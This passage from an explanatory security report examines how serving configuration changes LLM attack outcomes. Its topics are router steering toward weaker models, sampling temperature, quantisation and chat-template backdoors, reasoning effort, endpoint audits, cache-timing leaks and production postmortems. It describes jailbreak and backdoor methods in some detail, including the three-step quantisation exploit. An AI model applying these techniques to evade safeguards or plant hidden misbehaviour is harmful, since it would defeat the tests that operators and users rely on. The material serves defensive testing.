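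The models were GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, both now obsolete. Every attack succeeded against Mistral-7B, whether the request was plain, had an optimised string of characters added, or used persuasion. Against GPT-4o, the success rates for these three types of attack were 0, 0 and 60 percent. For plain requests, the matrix-factorisation router would therefore give a success rate of about 96 percent, compared with 50 percent if a coin toss chose the model. The gap between the models is probably much smaller in a current product, but the routing error doesn't depend on that gap. A router trained only to predict difficulty can still classify a short harmful question as simple.

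Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers from Amazon. One sent 69 percent of the harmful requests to the stronger model, and the other sent 10 percent. They didn't measure how often attacks succeeded on those models, so the low figure doesn't show that the second router was unsafe.

### Steering the router

Shafran and colleagues tested whether an attacker could choose the route by putting a short string of tokens before the request. To find the string, they repeatedly picked one position at random, tried 32 replacement tokens, and kept whichever version got the highest router score. They optimized the string without any request attached, so the same string could be used with every request.

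When the attacker knew the router, the strings moved 73 to 100 percent of weak-model requests to the strong model. Strings made for one router also worked on others, though less reliably. Instructing the router to treat a request as difficult did not work well, but in Kassem's experiment, adding maths or coding keywords changed the route 98 percent of the time. The routers seem to respond more to a request's appearance than to instructions in it.

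Shafran and colleagues also tried 40 strings on commercial routers. On Unify, the strings moved 79 to 91 percent of weak-model requests to the strong model, depending on which open-source router the strings came from, and raised costs by a factor of about 1.7. On NotDiamond, they moved only 15 to 21 percent when the strong model was GPT-4o. On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 strings sent every request to GPT-4o, which cost over eight times as much, and the others had no effect.

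All of these attacks tried to get queries sent to the *stronger* model, either for better answers or to raise the victim's bill. Shafran and colleagues left for future work whether routing could be used to evade safeguards. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same four open-source routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. The test used 50 harmful questions, each in one direct and four jailbreak versions, with thresholds set to split traffic about evenly between the two models. Without routing, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4 percent of these prompts and Mixtral to 76.0 percent.

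The table shows the most effective steering attack on each router. The last column gives the result of applying the formula above to the new share of requests that reached Mixtral.

| Router | Share sent to Mixtral | Measured jailbreak success | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 50.0% → 96.2% | 42.8% → 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Similar past questions | 50.4% → 72.6% | 45.2% → 58.9% | 58.0% |
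| Llama-based | 50.0% → 67.0% | 40.4% → 50.8% | 54.4% |
| BERT | 50.0% → 61.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% | 50.7% |

The predictions are within 4 points of the measurements. The added strings therefore caused harm mostly by changing which model handled the request, with little effect on how either model responded. Testers can attack each model separately and use the worst result to estimate what a successful steering attack would achieve.

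Steering requests towards the weaker model was harder than steering them towards the stronger one. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because adding a string makes a request look more complex, especially if the string is gibberish. Against the Llama-based router, two of the three attacks slightly reduced the number of requests sent to Mixtral, the weaker model. Acme's vulnerability would depend heavily on which router it uses.

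### Adversa AI's claim about GPT-5

In August 2025, the security company Adversa AI announced that users could make ChatGPT send requests to a weaker model by adding a few ordinary words. Screenshots in Adversa AI's *PROMISQROUTE* show the default GPT-5 setting refusing a jailbreak, then complying once the words are added. When the testers selected the reasoning model by hand, it refused.

That is evidence that the added words helped a jailbreak, at least in the examples shown, but it isn't good evidence that they changed the route. Adversa reports no success rates or number of attempts, and concedes that it couldn't be sure which model had answered. It inferred a smaller model from the speed of the reply, but a request for a quick answer could also make the same model reason less. A jailbreak that fails once may also work on a second try. Testing began the day after GPT-5's release, and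 Fortune (2025) reported problems with the router that week.

Adversa named GPT-4 models among the possible destinations, and SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* added GPT-3.5. OpenAI's system card names only versions of GPT-5. SecurityWeek's article includes no comment from OpenAI, which seems not to have replied publicly. Zhang and colleagues cite Adversa's claim as a real-world example, but they didn't test GPT-5, so their paper doesn't independently confirm it.

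The system card shows that the route could affect safety. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, the reasoning model gave unsafe answers 0.5 percent of the time and the faster model 6.6 percent. This gap is far smaller than the one between GPT-4o and Mixtral, but an attacker would still prefer the faster model.

The router Adversa described has since changed. In December 2025, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had stopped automatically sending harder questions from free and Go users to the reasoning model.

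### Defending a router

One defence is to reject unnatural-looking text by its *perplexity*, which is high when a language model assigns the text low probability. Against one router, Shafran and colleagues caught 97 percent of their attacks this way, with 3 percent false alarms. They then changed the attack to favour natural-looking strings, and the same threshold caught none. In Zhang's tests, a majority vote among four routers gave almost no protection because the strings worked on all of them.

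Zhang and colleagues built a detector called RerouteGuard that compares each new request with four ordinary ones. A small neural network judges whether the two requests in each pair are of the same kind, and the detector blocks the new request if most of the pairs don't match. It stopped all the known attacks in the main test and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of complex but legitimate requests. When attackers with full access also optimised against the detector, 26 to 32 percent of attacks got through. These tests used attacks that steered simple questions to the stronger model. It is less clear whether the detector works as well against attempts to reach the weaker model.

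A team can also choose the model without relying on the user's text. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends routing on information the application controls, such as the type of task or account. Acme could send every conversation that might lead to a refund to its most resistant model, however simple the message looks. This costs more, because a cheaper model could handle some of those messages, but customers can't change the routing by rewording them. If Acme does route on the text, it should assume that an attacker can reach every model in the pool, including the fallbacks, and choose models and permissions accordingly.

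A router can also be trained to choose the safest model for each request. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) found that this helped little when the requests differed from those the router had learned from. With two models, using the one that did better on the training data for every request gave harmful answers 23.0 percent of the time, and the router lowered this by 0.7 percentage points. With 44 models, the single best model on the training data gave harmful answers 11.3 percent of the time, and the router lowered this by 3.1 points.

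Timing is a bigger problem for agents because a router usually chooses a model before the agent calls any tools, so it can't take into account an injection in a tool result. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, even a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most 2 points. Acme's router has the same limitation if it chooses a model based on the customer's complaint, before the application retrieves the poisoned ticket.

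Bhatti and Vaddina also found that an attacker who knew which model would answer could choose a better injection, which reduced GPT-5.4's rate of visibly recognising the attack by 19.6 points. Acme needs to log which model answered, but it has little reason to show customers the model's name.

Routing can also fail by accident, as it did at Anthropic in 2025, which the section on case reports covers.

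### Sampling temperature

Even with a fixed model and prompt, the server has to choose each token from a list of probabilities. The model gives each possible token *i* a score $z_i$, and the server converts the scores into probabilities using the *temperature*, *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model scores the first token of a refusal 4 points higher than the first token of compliance. If these are the only options, the chance of compliance is 0.03 percent at a temperature of 0.5, 1.8 percent at 1 and 12 percent at 2. At a temperature of 0, the server always picks the highest score, so the model always refuses. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 for repeatability would record no failures. An attacker who tries 100 times against an application running at a temperature of 1 would have an 84 percent chance of getting the model to comply at least once.

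In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues varied temperature and two other sampling settings on 11 open models and kept the most harmful answer to each question. They reported that the rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to more than 95 percent. This increase combines the effect of the settings with the effect of making many attempts. If each attempt had a 6 percent chance of success, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one harmful answer about 95 percent of the time, even if no setting were unusually dangerous.

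In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Larsen gave four open models 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that determines the server's random choices). Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got a refusal under some combinations and compliance under others. A team should therefore test at the temperature it uses in production and run each attack several times, because some of the variation comes from the seed alone.

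### Quantisation

Quantisation stores weights at lower precision to save memory. If the stored values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Each change is small, but a model has billions of weights, and the errors can add up.

Ordinary quantisation often does little harm if it isn't too aggressive. Hong, Duan and colleagues found in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) that 4-bit models largely kept the original models' trustworthiness, while 3-bit compression could reduce it considerably. These results are averages over older models, and a small average change doesn't rule out a large change for a particular attack.

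An attacker who publishes weights can make the difference large on purpose. Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed how in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024):

1. Train a model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code.
2. Work out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. In the example above, a weight of 0.31 can move anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35.
3. Train the model to behave well again, keeping every weight within its range.

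The full-precision model now passes its tests. Anyone who quantises it gets the misbehaving version back, because the rounded weights never changed. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers, whose more complicated rounding had made the original method hard to apply. The rate of insecure code differed by up to 88.7 percentage points between the compressed and full-precision versions.

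This attack requires a malicious publisher, so we can infer little from it about weights from a developer that Acme trusts. But it does show that a test of the full-precision model doesn't necessarily cover the quantised one.

Quantisation is part of the configuration, but it changes the numbers the server computes with, so a quantised copy is a different model for testing purposes. A developer's test covers that copy only if the developer tested it, or if someone has shown that quantisation makes little difference to the attacks in question. If a host quantises the weights after the developer's tests, the host or Acme has to test them again. The section on audits covers ways to check which version an endpoint is serving.

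### Chat templates

A *chat template* adds markers to the model's input to show where the system prompt, each user message and each reply begin and end. Models are trained on a particular format, so serving a model with a different one may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues exploited this in *ChatBug* (2024). In one attack, they changed or removed the expected markers. In another, they wrote text past the end of the user's turn, so that the model appeared to have already started answering. Both attacks got harmful answers from models that normally refused. The first requires control over the raw text sent to the model, which Acme's customers shouldn't have. The second may be possible if Acme's software fails to remove markers that customers type themselves.

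The template can also carry an attack. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (2026) describes templates that add a hidden instruction when a user's message contains a certain phrase. Across 18 open models with unchanged weights, the phrase lowered factual accuracy from 90 to 15 percent on average, while questions without the phrase were unaffected. A team that verifies only the weights it downloads would miss this, so teams also need to check the template and test with the same one they use in production.

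### Reasoning effort

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much they write. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists "high" as that model's default, so a team that lowers the setting to save money is no longer running the default configuration.

More reasoning gives a model more chances to detect that a request conflicts with its instructions. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They kept the o1-preview and o1-mini models fixed and let them reason for longer. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, but it didn't for some requests where the boundary between acceptable and harmful was unclear, perhaps because longer reasoning doesn't help when the rule is ambiguous.

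Wu, Xiang and colleagues found a similar benefit for smaller open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). They also found that the benefit can reverse when the attacker can see the reasoning, because a longer chain of reasoning has more places where a secret or harmful detail might appear. Tests of an application that shows customers the model's reasoning should therefore cover that text.

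Developers sometimes assume that results carry over from one level of effort to another. OpenAI didn't rerun its GPT-5 safety tests for a version that does more computation in parallel, because it considered the results for the standard reasoning model a strong substitute. That assumption is plausible if extra reasoning usually helps, but it would be much riskier for a lower effort setting.

### Hardware and batch size

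Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order can differ between chips, and on the same chip it can change with the number of requests processed at once (the batch size).

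Batch size usually has a tiny effect on a model's calculations, but it can change a token when two options have nearly equal scores, and every later token then follows from different text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers matched, though the server ran more slowly.

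Yuan, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that changing the type of chip, the number of chips or the batch size changed one small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9 percentage points, with the weights and prompts fixed and no random sampling. Long answers are especially sensitive because they contain more points where two tokens are almost equally likely and a small numerical difference can change which one is chosen.

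Neither experiment involved attacks. There is no obvious reason for rounding differences to favour the attacker, so they probably add noise to the attack success rate without consistently raising it. But a model that narrowly refuses an attack on a quiet test server may comply on a busy production one. So a tester who sees one refusal at temperature 0 can't assume that the next customer will get the same result.

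## Audits of running services and records of vulnerabilities

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the settings themselves. A company that rents a model usually can't see how it is served, because the host keeps most of the settings private. The company can still learn something about them by sending requests to the live service and studying the answers, how long they take to arrive, and whether the service should have answered.

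### Is the endpoint serving the right model?

An *endpoint* is a network address where a host accepts requests for a particular model. Suppose Acme rents an endpoint for an open-weight Llama model and wants to know whether the host is running the weights that Meta published or a quantised copy that nobody has tested. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole distributions of answers rather than two single answers, because at a temperature of 1 the same weights can give a different answer each time.

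The auditor puts the same prompts to a reference copy of the weights (*P*) and to the endpoint (*Q*), many times each, and tests the hypothesis that both sets of answers come from one distribution. For two answers to the same prompt, a function *k* counts the positions where they have the same token, or the same character if the host returns only text:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

The distance between the two sources, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

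$$D(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y'_P)]+\mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y'_Q)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

Suppose two reference answers match in 30 positions on average, two endpoint answers match in 34, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match in 28. Then *D* is 30 + 34 − 2 × 28 = 8. If the sources were identical, all three averages would be equal and *D* would be 0, apart from chance. To estimate the effect of chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups and recompute *D* many times. If 1 percent of the shuffles give a *D* of 8 or more, the p-value is 0.01.

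In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked models in a median of 77.4 percent of runs. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. Because the test misses real changes fairly often, passing it doesn't prove that the host is running the published weights.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine hosts. They found that 11 differed from Meta's weights, even though they counted both full-precision and 16-bit versions as faithful. They set the false-alarm rate at 1 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain more than one of the 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a coauthor, is a co-founder of that company.

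The result can depend on the prompts. Fireworks' endpoint for Llama 3.1 8B passed when the task was to continue Wikipedia passages but failed on coding and general instructions, so Acme should run the test on billing questions. Acme could also compare the endpoint's current answers with its answers from last month. This would show whether the service had changed, and it would work for a closed model too.

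A failed test shows that the answers differ but not why. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and on one task its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the sample answers from Perplexity were less varied than the reference answers. A host running the right weights could produce that pattern by using a lower temperature than requested.

### Substituted models and changed settings

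More recent audits look for hosts that charge for one model and serve another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without disclosing how they get it. They identified 17 such services, used in 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three services. They mainly used fingerprinting, which sends a service a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

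Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Some of these matches are consistent with a seller cutting costs, such as at two services where "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But in four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller has little to gain from that, so these cases may be fingerprinting errors or changes made by the reseller's own supplier. In a controlled trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3 percent of endpoints that served the advertised model, but the trial covered only three models, and real hosts may use system prompts and settings that it didn't include.

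The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are more relevant to configuration. The fingerprint matched the advertised model at all three services, yet accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent, compared with 84 percent through Google's own API. The weights may have been right and the problem may have come from something else, such as a hidden prompt, a limit on answer length or disabled reasoning. Zhang and colleagues caution that a gap like this doesn't identify its cause. The three services also agreed with Google's answers at almost the same rate, just under 50 percent, which might mean that they share a supplier or some software.

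Safety results also differed. An attack that disguises a harmful request by reversing its characters scored 0.90 for harmfulness against Gemini through Google's API and about 0.67 through the resellers. A red team that worked through a reseller would have thought Gemini safer than it was. The lower score may reflect weaker ability rather than greater caution, since a model that does badly on medical questions may also fail to decode reversed text.

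Honest hosts make changes as well. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists temperature, limits on unlikely tokens, default system prompts and serving software among the choices that hosts usually leave undocumented. It argues that comparing an endpoint with a single reference deployment confuses these choices with substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measures how often one audit makes that mistake:

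| What changed at the endpoint | Flagged as a substitution |
|---|---|
| Temperature, slightly | 8% |
| Temperature, to 1.5 or 2 | 30% |
| Temperature, to 0 | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, between minimum and high | 61% |
| The model itself | 78% |

The paper's conclusion that the audit can tell a swapped model from a changed setting holds for small changes in temperature. However, the audit flagged a change in reasoning effort almost as often as a real substitution. The audit also estimates the share of answers that came from another model, which separates these two cases better. The estimate was 14 percent for the change in reasoning effort and 53 percent for the substitution.

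Whether such a flag is a false alarm depends on the purpose of the test. A customer checking a bill wants to ignore changes in temperature and reasoning effort, but a security tester wants to detect them because both can affect whether an attack works, as the experiments on serving settings showed. For Acme, any detectable change is a reason to rerun its attacks, even if the host is serving the model it advertises.

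Partial substitution is harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest host could mix answers from two models at random, or recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the right model. If a host sends a share ρ of requests to another model *P′*, the distance defined above becomes

$$D(P,Q)=\rho^2\,D(P,P')$$

When a host sends 10 percent of requests to another model (ρ = 10 percent), the distance is only 1 percent of what a full substitution would give. But if the host picks those requests at random, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of reaching the other model at least once. Honest hosts can also mix models, through canary releases and fallback rules.

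According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), outside auditors typically see only a fixed user interface and control neither the sampling nor the logs. The host could answer most of their questions from its own records.

Tools, like models, can change while keeping the same name. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and found 370 that had moved to a different host under the same name. Among servers with more than one version, half had changed their description, software packages or address between versions. Most of these changes may be routine maintenance, but each one changes the configuration of any assistant that uses the server.

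### A leak through response times

Hosts often keep the KV cache after a request ends so they can reuse it when a later request begins with the same text. The model gives the same answer, but its first token arrives sooner. If customers share the cache, one customer can send a text and infer from a fast reply that another customer recently sent something with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested for this with accounts they controlled:

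1. A "victim" account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, between 1 and 25 times.
2. An "attacker" account in a different organisation sends a prompt that shares the first 95 percent and records the time to the first token.
3. The attacker also times new random prompts, which can't be in the cache.
4. The researchers collect 250 times of each kind and compare the two distributions.

Gu and colleagues' test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of response times. For example, if 80 percent of the matching prompts but 10 percent of the new ones get a reply within 0.3 seconds, the gap at that point is 0.7. They required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, so their detections are very unlikely to be due to chance.

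In September and October 2024, the researchers detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), different customers shared the cache. At OpenAI and Azure, they shared it for an embedding model but not for GPT-4o mini. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the researchers found sharing only within an organisation, which matched the two companies' documentation and suggests that the method works. However, the method can miss a cache. DeepSeek's documentation describes one that the researchers couldn't detect from response times.

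Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service. The findings are now two years old, so they don't show which providers share caches today. Repeating a test on a cheap chat model would have cost at most about $8 at 2024 prices.

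This is the clearest known case of a configuration leak that does not depend on a model error. The model answered every request correctly, and no test of refusals or prompt injection could have found the problem. Only the host can fix it, by giving each user a separate cache or delaying replies that use the cache.

How much an attacker could gain is less clear. Gu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct anyone's prompt one token at a time, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token and each guess entered the cache, which spoiled later measurements. Detection was also unreliable for short prompts. The realistic attack is to confirm a guess, such as whether someone has submitted a particular long document. Filling in a blank in a known template may also be feasible.

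A cache limited to one organisation doesn't fully protect Acme's customers from each other, because Acme probably sends all their requests through one account. One customer might be able to tell from response times whether another's conversation began with the same text. Acme's own software would add noise to those times. Gu and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but Acme could test it with two test customer accounts.

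### Counting exposed servers

A more basic problem for companies that run their own models is that strangers may be able to reach the server. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, to search for the usual ports, page titles and response headers of 15 programs. By April 2025, they had found 320,102 publicly reachable services.

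A reachable service may still be protected. Hou and colleagues sent requests without logging in to samples of services for 13 of the programs. Of 384 servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, 309 (80 percent) responded to at least one request. Only 10 of 362 servers (3 percent) running vLLM, a program designed for heavier use, did. Scaled up, the samples suggest that about 133,000 services would respond, roughly 94 percent of them running Ollama. The headline count is therefore more than twice the number of services that appear to be open.

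A later count by a security company, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), shows how much these figures depend on the method. Censys found 21,100 Ollama hosts in one day. It then removed machines running more than 45 services, which were probably honeypots (decoys set up to attract attackers). About 10,600 hosts remained, and 1,500 of them answered a test question. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days of scanning. Of these, 36 percent were seen only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The counts are compatible because the first covers a single day and the second adds up hosts seen over almost ten months.

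SentinelLABS also reports that 48 percent of the hosts advertised tool calling, and describes these hosts as configured for action. That description is probably too strong, because advertising tool calling means that a model can produce tool calls, and a scan can't show whether anyone has connected a tool to it.

The sources disagree about whether Ollama is open to the public by default. Hou and colleagues write that it is, while SentinelLABS writes that it accepts connections only from its own machine until someone changes a setting. *InferD* (2026) agrees with SentinelLABS but adds that Ollama's documented setup for several users opens the server to the whole network. An operator who follows those instructions can therefore expose the server if nobody adds a firewall.

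Exposed vector databases, which store the embeddings and text used for retrieval, matter more for an application like Acme's. UpGuard (2025), a company that sells security services, found 1,170 internet-facing servers running the Chroma database in April 2025. It requested a list of collections from each server and then their contents. Of these servers, 406 returned data without a login, which Chroma doesn't require by default. Most of the 406 contained little of interest, but one appeared to hold customer-support chats for a chatbot to draw on.

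Anyone who can write to such a database can poison it directly. They can replace the real refund policy with a false one instead of filing a ticket and hoping that the search finds it. UpGuard demonstrated this kind of replacement but didn't report tampering with other people's databases. Outside researchers generally have to stop short of tampering, so they can count the open servers but not how many of them an attacker could exploit.

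Scans can also undercount. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) acknowledges that search engines may miss servers behind firewalls or on private networks. *Exposed by Design* (2026) needed 11 kinds of source to find 640 working MCP servers, because MCP servers don't use predictable ports. Acme can check itself without any of these estimates, by listing its own servers and trying to connect to each one from outside its network with no password.

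### What GitHub's advisories record

When someone finds a security flaw in open-source software, GitHub may publish an advisory that names the affected package and versions. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned LLM-related terms. After reading about each package, they judged that 35 concerned software whose main purpose was unrelated to LLMs.

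The 295 advisories cover 99 types of weakness from a standard catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration. Most are familiar to any security tester:

| Weakness | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Code injection | 24 |
| Command injection (general) | 22 |
| Unsafe loading of stored data, which can run an attacker's code | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's code in another user's browser) | 19 |
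| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 18 |

Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding flaw specific to LLMs, partly because advisories classify each flaw using an existing catalogue. Still, the counts are good evidence that ordinary security work covers much of this software. Code scanners, dependency updates and penetration tests already target every weakness in the table. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when the researchers collected the data, so updating isn't always enough.

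The researchers also labelled a random sample of 100 advisories using a list of LLM risks from OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security. They labelled 44 with supply-chain risk, 20 with excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act), and 18 with prompt injection, and an advisory could have more than one label. The supply-chain count is not very informative, because a flaw in a package that other software depends on is almost by definition a supply-chain risk.

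The combinations of weaknesses are more useful. In seven advisories, prompt injection, careless handling of the model's output and excessive agency occurred together. In a typical case, an attacker's text influences what the model writes in a tool call, and the software passes that output to a command line unchecked. The catalogue lists this as command injection, and the usual fix applies, which is to avoid building commands from untrusted text. But a tester who sends hostile input only to the web form might miss the route through the model. Acme needs conventional tests of its refund tool and tests of whether a poisoned ticket can reach the tool through the assistant.

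These advisories can't show how common configuration faults are. An advisory describes a flaw in a package that many people install, and users can respond by updating. If Acme's access filter runs too late, or its fallback rule sends rejected requests to a weak model, there is no faulty package for an advisory to name. Acme would fix the setting and probably tell nobody outside the company, unless the law required it to report a breach. A team that finds no advisories about its software can't conclude that its deployment is safe, because the search covers only the parts it shares with other companies.

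## Case reports from failures in production

Most public knowledge of faults in individual companies' deployments comes from case reports. Some are by the company that ran the service, and others are by outsiders who broke into it with or without permission. A case report can show that a fault is possible in a real product, and sometimes how it arose, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar deployments ran without trouble.

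### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the company's servers and software.

One was a routing error. From August 5, it sent about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of the model with a context window of 1 million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing (how the system spreads requests over its servers) sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

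About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. This is higher than the 16 percent figure for individual requests because each person sends many messages. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

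The misrouting rate also depended on where a customer bought the model. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests. A tester who used Google's service would almost certainly have missed the fault, even while one in six requests on Anthropic's own platform was misrouted.

Another fault was a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From August 25, these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

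The last fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Anthropic's programs computed token probabilities in 16-bit precision, but the compiler carried out some of the steps in 32-bit. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes the program dropped the most likely token. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been masking a deeper bug, in which a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

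That bug appeared only at certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could change its behaviour. Batch size mostly added noise in the experiments on serving settings, but in this case the number of requests a server was processing at once could affect whether a customer got a sensible answer. Anthropic confirmed the bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The company switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

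Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations before it released changes, and it used canary releases, but none of these caught the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer to a benchmark question may still be right. The evaluations were also noisy. At a misrouting rate of 0.8 percent, only about four questions in a 500-question benchmark would have gone to the wrong servers. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with the load-balancing change.

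Anthropic responded by building evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and by deciding to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. Where the evaluations run matters as much as how sensitive they are, because a test on a separate server would never have passed through the faulty load balancer.

As far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell, these were reliability failures. The company doesn't report whether the faults changed how often Claude refused harmful requests. They might have, since a refusal can depend on a single token.

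### Three product changes in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) explains another month of complaints. This time the servers were working, and customers who called the API directly weren't affected. The causes were in the software that Claude Code and two related products put between the user and the model.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays for most tasks. Users then complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7. The tests had detected the loss of intelligence, but Anthropic had thought it worth accepting and its customers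 disagreed.

On March 26, Claude Code was changed to save money when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, by which time the stored cache had expired. It would delete the model's older reasoning from the conversation before sending it again. This should have happened once, but a bug made it happen on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept editing code with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people ran through their usage limits so quickly.

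The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated changes helped hide it: a message-queue experiment that ran only inside Anthropic, and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Neither change would have looked relevant to anyone deciding whether the test setup was close enough to production. The bug also appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour and then resumed, a case that is easy to leave out of a test suite.

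On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

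Removing one line while keeping the weights fixed can show a setting's effect. But the 3 percent comes from one evaluation in a larger set, so the average effect was probably smaller.

Anthropic had decided seven months earlier to evaluate its production systems continuously, yet neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced these problems at first, probably because the two sets of faults were in different places. An evaluation that sends requests to the production API passes through the real load balancer but skips Claude Code's system prompt, default effort and handling of idle sessions. Anthropic doesn't say whether it was also running evaluations through the product itself. For Acme, the equivalent would be to test through the chat window customers use, since calls to the model's API would miss most of Acme's own settings.

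Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will gradually release changes that might make the product less intelligent.

### Old instructions in Grok

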